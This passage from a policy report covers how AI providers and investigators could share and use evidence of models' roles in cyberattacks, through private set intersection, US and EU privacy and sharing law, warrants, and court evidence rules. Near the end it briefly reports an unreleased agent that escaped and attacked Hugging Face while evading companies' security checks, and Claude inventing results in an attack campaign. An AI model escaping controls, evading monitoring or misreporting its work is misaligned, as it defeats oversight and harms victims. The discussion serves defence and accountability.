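| Network address and times | Moderate; many people may share the address | A user's approximate location, home or workplace |
| Account and payment details | High for linking accounts at different companies | A person's identity |
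| Full prompts and outputs | Very high; an investigator can judge meaning and intent | Potentially anything the user discussed |

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or piece of text. The same input always gives the same code, but a small change to the input normally gives a completely different one.

Stolen tokens are the best evidence to share first, once the victim has canceled them, because searching for them reveals nothing about customers who never handled them. Account details would be more useful for finding an attacker's other accounts, but a provider should normally require a match on other evidence before sharing them.

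Companies can protect a long random token by sharing only its hash, but this doesn't work for an IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of network address. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so there are only 2³² possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion hashes per second, which a modern graphics card can exceed, a recipient could hash every possible address in about four seconds and see which one matches. Trying every possible token with 128 random bits at the same speed would take about 10²² years, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

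Email addresses and phone numbers are also easy to guess from existing lists. Companies could mix a secret key into the hash to stop outsiders from doing this, but any participant with the key could still try every IPv4 address.

### Private set intersection with two short lists

*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. One common version uses the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

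Suppose providers A and B each have three suspicious items. They use the same public rule to turn each item into a number:

| Provider A's list | Number | Provider B's list | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | 4 | Server domain | 9 |
| Server domain | 9 | File hash | 16 |
| Account name | 25 | Different account name | 36 |

A chooses 3 as its secret power, and B chooses 5. They have agreed in advance on the number 107, and after each multiplication they keep only the remainder from dividing by it.

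1. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends B the results: 64, 87 and 3. For the domain, 9³ is 729, which leaves a remainder of 87.
2. B raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order: 34, 49 and 29.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends A the results in random order, say 83, 92 and 48.
4. A raises these to the power of 3 and gets 86, 49 and 61.
5. A compares the two final lists. The number 49 is in both, and it is second in A's list, so the shared item is the domain.

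The domain gives 49 on both sides because (9³)⁵ and (9⁵)³ are both 9¹⁵. A also learns that B has three items, but not what the other two are. B learns only the length of A's list until A reports the match. Real systems use far larger numbers, because either company could work out the other's secret power from numbers this small by trying every possible power.

The method also prevents the quick attack on IPv4 addresses, because A doesn't know B's secret power and so can't calculate B's version of all 4.3 billion addresses on its own. A could still put guesses in its list. If it entered the email addresses of a million people, it would learn which of them B considered suspicious. The companies would therefore need limits on the size and number of lists, and perhaps an auditor to check that the items came from a real investigation.

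Private set intersection finds only exact matches. If one provider's log contains "collect the staff list" and the other's contains "find out who works there", the numbers computed from those phrases will be unrelated. The providers could find near-copies by comparing short runs of words, as in the earlier phishing example, but this would still miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

Other systems try to match text more flexibly. Park and colleagues cite BinaryShield, in which separate AI services share fingerprints of prompts they have already flagged as malicious. But the more loosely such a system matches prompts, the more often it will connect unrelated users.

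A match may also come from the victim's own investigation rather than the attack, as in a search of a single provider's logs, so someone still has to read the sessions for context.

### An outside investigator

Providers could instead let an outsider they both trust examine their records. The outsider could recognize paraphrased prompts, compare times and ask what each provider had deleted. OpenAI set a partial precedent when it let three researchers examine its agents' transcripts, but those came from its own tests, not customers' conversations.

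| | Private set intersection | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Finds exact matches | Yes | Yes |
| Finds paraphrases | No | Often |
| Can judge intent | No | Yes, if enough of the conversation survives |
| Who sees unmatched items | Only the provider that has them | The investigator may see many of them |
| Speed | Potentially minutes, once the system exists | Probably days or weeks |
| Main danger | Participants enter guesses or false items | Leaks, mistakes or bias by the investigator |

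The two methods would work well together. Suppose two providers each have 10,000 suspicious sessions, and private set intersection finds a rare indicator that appears in 12 sessions at each. An investigator could read those 24 sessions instead of all 20,000. This would miss an attacker whose sessions at the two providers share no exact indicator, so in a serious case the investigator might also need to read a wider selection.

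### The US law on sharing

The main US law on sharing cyberthreat information between companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before it, companies hesitated to share this information because of antitrust, data protection and transparency laws, according to FDD's *U.S. Cybersecurity at Risk Without Congressional Action* (2025). The Act allows them to share it with each other and with the government. It protects them from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and exempts the shared information from public disclosure laws.

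Before sharing evidence, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat. The Congressional Research Service describes this rule more broadly than the statute does, saying that companies have to remove personal information. Under the statute's wording, a company could probably share an attacker's account name but might have to remove the names of other people in the attacker's conversation. Recent reviews by government inspectors found no sharing of personal information that broke these rules.

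The Act does not mention AI. It clearly covers technical evidence such as a malicious domain or stolen token. It is less clear whether it covers a long conversation with a chatbot, and it probably doesn't cover propaganda written by a model unless the propaganda is also part of a cyberattack. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argued that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should update them.

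Liability protection can also depend on where a company sends the information. According to *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article by the law firm Wiley, companies that share with the government are protected if they use the DHS process. This protection does not expressly extend to sharing with the FBI, even though the FBI may be investigating the attack.

Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term and has since extended it for short periods. The dates below come from Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the think tank CNAS (2026), Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), and Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

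| Date | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Extended to 30 January 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | Extended to 30 September 2026, with retroactive effect |
| September 2026 | Stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House introduced a funding bill with another extension |

The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but only days from expiring. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long extension unless Congress also restricts the government's contacts with social media companies. Matishak reports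 that Democrats will take over the Senate next year and that Maggie Hassan, who supports a ten-year extension, is likely to lead the committee.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. The uncertainty could affect AI providers more than older security companies, since AI providers are still setting up their exchanges. The retroactive extension in February helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time.

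Sharing would not automatically become illegal if the Act expired. In 2014, before the Act existed, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyberthreat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Antitrust law is mainly a problem if competitors use an exchange to coordinate prices, divide up customers or keep out a rival. An agreement requiring every provider to ban anyone on a shared list would be riskier than sharing stolen tokens and letting each provider decide how to respond. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

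### The case against broad sharing

The main danger for users is that one provider's mistake could make them lose their accounts with every provider. Suppose six providers each wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 users, independently of one another. A person with accounts at all six would almost never lose all of them. But if every provider automatically accepted the others' flags, the chance of losing all six would rise to about 1 in 170.

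Security researchers and victims who ask a model about an attack are especially likely to be flagged. If an attacker used a stolen API key, a shared list could lead other providers to ban the key's owner. Sharing a relay's network address could implicate hundreds of the relay's customers.

Attackers could also plant false evidence. Someone who mentioned a competitor's domain in a series of malicious prompts might get the domain onto a shared list, and other providers might then treat the competitor's employees as suspects. If several providers copied the entry from one another, an investigator could mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

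An exchange may also reveal trade secrets, such as who a provider's business customers are or how its detectors work. Even the length of a list used in private set intersection can suggest how much misuse a provider has found. Companies would share less if they expected competitors or regulators to use the information against them. The Forum warns that an exchange that triggers legal reporting duties could discourage sharing, and that sharing too much can make useful information harder to find.

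These problems are reasons to keep the exchange narrow and to record each item's source, reliability and expiry date. A match should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, and users should be able to appeal. If a provider withdraws an item, everyone who received it needs to know. Writing-style fingerprints can identify people or teams, so Park and colleagues also recommend restricting access to them and deleting those from harmless sessions first.

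SAFE's draft would prevent any single company from controlling the group's findings. That might protect smaller developers, but even an independently governed group can't correct a false indicator unless someone has access to the underlying evidence.

### Lessons from databases of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist content in December 2016. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which they founded the next year, took over managing it. A company that finds a terrorist video can add its hash without sharing the video or the identity of the person who posted it. Other companies compare the hash with uploads to their own services and decide for themselves what to do about a match. The database includes perceptual hashes, which change little when an image or video changes slightly, so companies can find some edited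 copies.

The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 showed both the value and the limits of this approach. Facebook reported removing 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so roughly 300,000 got past the initial block. People had edited the video in so many ways that Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the shared database.

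Civil liberties groups have criticized the database because outsiders can't easily check what it contains. A mistake in Meta's own, separate matching system shows why this matters. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a collection of images for automatic removal. According to Meta's Oversight Board in 2022, 215 people appealed and 98 percent of the appeals succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the collection until the Board took up the case. If Meta had shared the entry, other companies could have repeated the mistake.

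AI providers would have a harder task than platforms that look for known terrorist videos. Millions of people may upload the same video, but two attackers rarely send the same long prompt. A known terrorist video also breaks most platforms' rules no matter who uploads it, except for uses such as news reporting, while a stolen password in a prompt may have an innocent explanation.

Lantern, a program that technology companies launched in 2023 to combat child sexual exploitation, is closer to what AI providers would need, because its members also share information about accounts, such as usernames and email addresses. Members treat this information as leads and investigate for themselves before acting. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages.

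## Privacy, access and court rules for provider records

A provider may have the record that would identify an attacker's account but be unable to share it freely. The law can limit how long the provider keeps the record and who may receive it, and can affect whether a court will accept it as evidence. These rules depend largely on whether the record contains the conversation or only account details, and on who is asking for it.

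### What a US provider can disclose voluntarily

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects messages and files that people entrust to communication and computing companies. It does not stop a provider from searching its own logs, because the ban on unauthorized access in section 2701 exempts anything the company running the service authorizes (statute text as published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte). The provider's contracts and privacy promises may still limit such searches.

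Section 2702 bars a company that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications unless an exception applies. The company has more freedom to disclose other account records, such as names, network addresses and times.

| Who would receive the information | Prompts and outputs | Account details and times |
|---|---|---|
| The victim or another AI company | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent or the need to protect the provider's own rights or property | Allowed |
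| Police who have made no legal demand | Only under an exception, such as consent, the provider's own protection, or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury | Only under similar exceptions |

As a result, a provider can generally give an attacker's account name to a competitor, but it needs an exception or a legal demand before giving the same name to the FBI. The 2015 sharing Act described earlier offers another route for sharing information about cyberthreats.

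The emergency exception might cover ransomware that shuts down a hospital, but it would not normally cover the theft of a customer database. The exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property probably covers reporting someone who attacked the provider, but less clearly covers helping an unrelated victim.

A provider could often confirm that its model was involved without revealing the contents of a communication, which the law defines as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." The provider could probably tell a victim that a certain account used the model during the attack, but adding that the account asked for code to encrypt the victim's files would reveal contents.

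### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed. It covers *electronic communication services*, which let users send and receive messages, and *remote computing services*, which store or process data for the public. A chatbot user exchanges messages with a machine, so neither category clearly fits.

Pfefferkorn (2026), a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both prompts and replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as contents. Two other specialists in surveillance law, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, draw the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. A panel that the law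 firm Perkins Coie summarized in *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbot companies probably fall into both categories.

The US government seems to agree. In 2025, an agent applying for a warrant for ChatGPT records cited the Act's provisions for both types of service without saying which one OpenAI was. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard application for emails.

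The argument is weaker for providers that use customers' conversations for their own purposes. The Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company keeps it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they also used their customers' content for their own business. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. The same reasoning could exclude an AI company that trains on consumer chats, though its API business would have a better claim to coverage if the company doesn't train on API data.

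If the Act did not apply, a provider would be freer to give prompts to a victim, and a victim who sued could subpoena them. Police would probably still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a commercial provider stores. An article on the site of the legal directory Best Lawyers argues that prompts are content in the same sense as emails.

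The Perkins Coie panel warned that this expectation might be weaker if someone uses layers of AI agents or outside plug-ins, since more companies can see the data. Many attacks with AI agents fit this description because their requests may pass through a harness, a relay and several tool servers.

### Warrants, court orders and subpoenas

Section 2703 sets out how the government can compel a provider to disclose records:

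| Demand | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually only that the records are relevant; no judge has to approve it first | Name, address, session times, network addresses, means of payment |
| Court order under 2703(d) | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material | Other account records, but normally not the conversation |
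| Search warrant | Probable cause | Prompts and outputs |
| Preservation request under 2703(f) | Nothing in advance | No data, but the provider must keep a copy for 90 days, and for 90 more if asked |

The Act's text still lets the government get some older content without a warrant, but *Warshak* held this unconstitutional, and large technology companies generally insist on a warrant. OpenAI (2026) does so in its *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January. In its own policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", but doesn't specify which it requires for content.

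The preservation request may be the most urgent of these steps, since many API logs last only 30 days. A provider has to preserve only what it already has, so a request on day 31 may be too late. Private companies can't use section 2703(f), so a victim would have to report the attack to the police quickly and ask them to send the request. The victim can also write to the provider directly. If the provider expects to be sued over the attack, it has a duty to keep relevant evidence, but a provider with no stake in the dispute can generally keep deleting logs as usual until it receives a subpoena.

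The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records was similar to a search for a model's role in an attack. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators had no name or account, so they asked OpenAI which account had produced those exchanges. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

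In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) thinks this warrant was properly limited. The warrant required the account to match one specific prompt and two long, specific replies, which made a false match very unlikely. Investigators who recovered part of an attacker's session record could use the same approach.

A broader version, such as a demand for every account that had mentioned a victim's domain name, would be much more intrusive. In the earlier example of 2 million accounts, it would expose about 200 innocent users. Police have used such *reverse warrants*, which start with an event or search term instead of a suspect, to get location and search records from Google.

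In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a warrant for location records of phones that had been near a robbed credit union. It ruled 6–3 that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they demand such records from a technology company. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The ruling may also affect warrants that seek everyone who entered certain search terms. Courts could extend it to AI prompts too, but prompts are not location data, so lower courts could disagree about whether it applies.

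Legal demands for data can lead a provider to stop holding it. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. Google then moved location history onto users' own devices, so it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI companies consider similar changes, which would protect users but also remove the logs that investigators need to identify a model.

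OpenAI's policy could already be an obstacle. It requires government requests to identify the user account "unambiguously", and it is unclear how OpenAI would treat a warrant whose search terms matched several accounts.

Government requests for user data are still rare but growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, or 794 in total. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 content requests and disclosed data in response to 62. Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. These figures cover every kind of investigation, so they do not show how often police ask about cyberattacks.

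In one of the few other known cases, xAI gave the FBI a suspect's prompts to its Grok chatbot under a warrant. Slides from a Stanford course describe it as a stalking case with harassing messages and swatting (false emergency calls made to send armed police to someone's home). The FBI already knew the suspect and could name the account.

### A victim's own lawsuit

A company that was attacked may want to sue the attacker or the provider. The Stored Communications Act has no exception that lets a private party obtain the contents of communications with a civil subpoena. If the Act covers the chatbot, the company can subpoena the provider for account details but would normally have to get the prompts from the account holder.

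Even account details may be hard to get if the account holder is an anonymous criminal. OpenAI warns in its rules for civil requests that it may be unable to find an account from a name, network address, physical address or phone number alone, and a network address is often the best lead in a victim's logs. If the user is the other party in the lawsuit, OpenAI may also object until the victim has tried to get the records from the user.

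Legal protection for material prepared for litigation, called *work product*, can also limit access to provider records. In a New York state case, the lender Alpha Tech Lending sued its former president, John Recchio III, and subpoenaed OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. Recchio was representing himself and had used ChatGPT to prepare his case. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that the judge blocked the subpoena in June because the chats were work product. The plaintiffs said they would appeal. The ruling would not protect prompts used to carry out an attack, but it might protect a suspect's later conversation with a chatbot about how to defend against the accusation.

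### The New York Times case and preserved chats

A lawsuit unrelated to an attack can also change which records exist. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written.

The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, including some that privacy laws required it to erase. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), describes what followed. The court soon refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI. In October it approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests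 from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving data from selected accounts.

Because of a copyright case, a deleted chat from July 2025 could still exist and might help someone investigating an attack from that summer. A deleted chat from November would probably be gone. The investigator would still need a warrant or another legal basis to obtain any surviving chat.

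The same lawsuit later forced OpenAI to hand over some of its logs. OpenAI first offered a sample of 20 million conversations, then tried to hand over only those containing terms related to the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the full sample in November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

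Stein thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. He also wrote that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interests were weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. The Supreme Court was less sympathetic to that kind of reasoning in *Chatrie* six months later, although that case was about police searches, not civil lawsuits.

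The sample of 20 million logs would be of little use for investigating attacks. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample is at most about 1 in 1,000 of them. Even if an attack took 50 conversations, a random sample would have at most about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. The logs would also lack names, and protective orders normally bar the parties from using the data outside the lawsuit.

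### European limits on keeping and transferring logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a prompt as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. Under Article 5, a company must collect such data for specific purposes, use it only in ways compatible with those purposes, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than they require.

The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period for logs. It recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A provider could probably defend keeping all its logs for 30 days to detect misuse, and flagged ones for longer, but it would be much harder to defend storing everyone's prompts for five years in case the police asked for them.

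The same principles apply to searches. Looking for a victim's stolen token is easier to justify than reading every conversation about the victim. When a provider processes data only on a business customer's behalf, it normally has to follow the customer's instructions, so its contract should say whether it can search for misuse.

An attacker might ask a provider to erase their data. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many situations, but the provider can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep it.

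Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a non-EU court or authority to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the provider needs another legal ground for the transfer. US law requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In findings published on GovInfo, Congress acknowledged that the Stored Communications Act can require a disclosure that foreign law prohibits, and described international agreements as a way to resolve the conflict.

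OpenAI divides its users between two companies, with OpenAI Ireland serving those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under its January 2026 policy, police outside Ireland are to request records through mutual legal assistance or another government channel. That can be slow, and the provider may keep deleting records on its usual schedule unless someone also arranges to preserve them.

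### Whether the e-Evidence Regulation reaches AI providers

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, is meant to speed up cross-border requests for data within the EU. An authority in one participating country can send a production order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. The provider normally has 10 days to respond, or 8 hours in an emergency. An authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension. OpenAI wrote its policy before these rules applied, so its advice to use diplomatic channels may be out of date for many EU investigations.

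The Regulation does not mention chatbots. It covers communication services, domain and network-address services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other or that store or process data for them. Services that qualify because they store or process data are covered only if storage is "a defining component" of the service.

- **Chat apps with saved conversations.** These are probably covered, since users return to old chats and upload files. A provider could still argue that its main service is generating answers and that storage is secondary.
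- **APIs that keep only abuse logs.** The argument for coverage is weaker, because the provider stores the logs for its own safety checks and customers can't usually retrieve them.
- **General cloud platforms.** Companies such as AWS are much more clearly covered for their storage services. That does not settle the status of every AI service they sell.

Attacks on computer systems are among the crimes for which authorities can demand content. But production orders normally go to the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to process the data. For a business API, the controller is often the customer, not the AI provider. The Regulation lets authorities send an order to the provider if they can't identify the controller or if contacting it might harm the investigation. This exception would matter when the customer is the suspected attacker.

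The Regulation covers only data the provider already has when it receives the order. It does not require the provider to keep logs in advance, and victims can't use it themselves.

### When a provider must report its model's role

Providers sometimes have to report an incident without being asked. The two most relevant laws are Article 55 of the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026.

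| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Incidents | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Mostly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls |
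| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| Unreleased models | Disputed | Included |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these models. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and to identify the model.

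Neither law would make a provider report every attack its model assisted. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. A criminal who used a model to write malware and stole a small company's data would fall far below that threshold. The AI Act has lower thresholds, but it is still unclear how serious a data theft must be before a provider has to report it.

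The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Article 55 may not have applied to the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The article's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI described this one as an internal research model that it had never released.

The argument is fairly strong because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned tests outside a laboratory, so it poorly fits agents that escaped from one. However, under the Act's recitals, providers should evaluate models before release and manage serious risks throughout a model's life. It would be strange if a provider had to assess the danger of an escape but not report an actual one.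 OpenAI might also have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role in the attack if it had already placed that model on the EU market.

SB 53 deals with internal models more directly. It applies to developers that have trained a sufficiently large model, whether or not they have released it, and they must say in an incident report whether internal use was involved. The hard part would be deciding whether the incident was serious enough to report. The clause on deception might apply, since METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. But the clause covers only deception that is directed at the developer, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

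These reports might not help the victim, because California exempts them from its public records law and the EU has its own confidentiality rules. A provider also can't report its model's role until it knows the model was involved, which took time in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Keeping logs doesn't help with this if no one checks them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses to require notice of such incidents in their contracts with AI companies, but Hugging Face could have been attacked by a company it had no contract with.

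State governments can also demand that a company keep or hand over its records, even if no incident-reporting law applies. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

### A matching log in a US federal court

Suppose a provider's log shows an account submitting a victim's stolen token at 14:05 and the model replying with a command that appears in the victim's log seconds later. Before a jury can see the provider's log, prosecutors must show that it is authentic and that the rule against *hearsay* does not exclude it. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove that the statement is true.

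Authenticity should be fairly easy to show. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a record came from a system that produces accurate results, so an engineer may not have to appear in court just to authenticate it. Rule 902(14) offers a similar method for copied files, such as session records from an attacker's disk. A matching hash can show that the copy is identical to the original, but not that the original was genuine.

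The hearsay rule affects different parts of the log in different ways:

- **Account records, times and model version.** Rule 803(6) admits business records that a company made at or near the time, kept in the course of regular activity and created as a regular practice. Purely automatic entries may not be hearsay at all, because no person made a statement.
- **Prompts.** Storing a user's words does not make the provider a witness to whether they are true. A federal appeals court refused in 2016 to treat the content of Facebook chats as Facebook's business records for this reason. But prosecutors can usually introduce a defendant's own statements, once they have enough evidence that the defendant wrote them.
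- **Replies.** A model isn't a person, so the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover its statements. Prosecutors who only want to show that the model wrote a command don't need to prove that the reply was true.

If an API key was stolen, the prompts could be much harder to use as evidence. The log may clearly connect the key to the attack but still leave doubt about who typed the prompts.

The model's replies would be more troublesome if prosecutors used them to prove what happened. Models can invent results, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a reply describing a successful break-in is good evidence of what the model wrote but poor evidence that the break-in succeeded.

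Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the criminal. Under his proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements through the exceptions they already apply to statements by people.

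A defendant might also claim that someone used AI to forge a session record. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which helps draft the federal rules, has a working draft of Rule 901(c) for such disputes. The defendant would have to offer evidence from which a reasonable person could find that this record was forged, not just claim that AI can forge files. The prosecutors would then have to show that the record was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed adopting the rule, partly because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey, only 15 judges reported dealing with suspected deepfakes.

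### A clean search in court

A provider's failure to find a match can also be evidence. Rule 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry in business records to show that something did not happen. In the standard example in *Absence Of Business Records*, a rental company testifies that a search of its computer found no rental of a stolen car, to show that no customer had rented it.

Comparing an AI provider to a rental company works only if the provider would have kept a record of the attacker's request. A rental company presumably records every rental and keeps the records for some time, but an AI provider may have deleted the prompts or never had them. Rule 803(7) applies only if the business regularly kept that kind of record, and the other side can argue that the circumstances make the search untrustworthy.

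A judge might therefore admit a search of billing records but exclude a search of prompts that had mostly expired. If the judge admitted both, the lawyers could still argue about how much each search proves, using the kind of calculation described earlier.

The purpose of the search also matters, because logs that a provider creates during normal operation are business records, but a report written for a trial usually isn't one. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that if a clerk's certificate stating that a search found no record is used against a criminal defendant, the defendant has the right to question the clerk. Prosecutors who wanted to rule out other models by showing that a provider's search found nothing would therefore probably need the person who did the search to testify. A defendant who offered the same result would not face that constitutional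 problem, though the other rules would still apply.

### A stylometric result in court

An opinion that Claude wrote a script would normally have to come from an expert. Under Rule 702, the side offering the opinion must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether other specialists accept it.

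Stylometry has some support from published tests, in which several teams achieved high accuracy on short lists of known models. But an expert could not fairly apply those accuracy rates to a short piece of malware by an unknown author.

A court would be more likely to admit a narrower opinion. For example, an expert could say that the script's features are four times as common in Claude's code as in code by three other named models, and explain how they tested this on similar scripts. Saying only that Claude wrote the script would ignore models outside the test. The defense would also want the samples and the classifier, and might be unable to repeat the test if the provider had withdrawn the model.

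The person who ran the comparison would be the safest witness, because another analyst might not be allowed to testify in their place. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when a substitute expert can present an absent analyst's findings in a criminal trial.

The rules offer less protection when someone presents an AI tool's answer without an expert. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but the committee found that it does not clearly apply when an ordinary witness runs the program. For example, an employee might paste the script into a chatbot, ask which model wrote it and report the answer in court. The experiments by Barkhordar and Thapa show how unreliable such an answer can be.

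Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. Public comments were mixed, and many people thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A revised draft from May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system works but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. Judges would also consider whether anyone had tested the system in conditions similar to the case, what records it deletes and whether someone else can reproduce its output.

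The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to hear from technology experts in the fall. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. It may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a judge who wants to exclude an unreliable chatbot answer has to use existing rules, for example by finding that the witness is giving an expert opinion without being an expert, or that the answer would mislead the jury.

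### Different standards of proof

Getting evidence admitted is easier than winning a case with it. In the example at the start, a formatting habit raised the probability that the attacker used a certain model to 75 percent. Here is how far that would go in three settings:

| Setting | Standard | Effect of a 75 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Far too low for any fact that prosecutors must prove |
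| Civil trial | Usually more likely than not | Enough in principle, though courts are often wary of statistics alone |
| US intelligence assessment | No minimum; analysts state a probability and their confidence in it | "Likely" |

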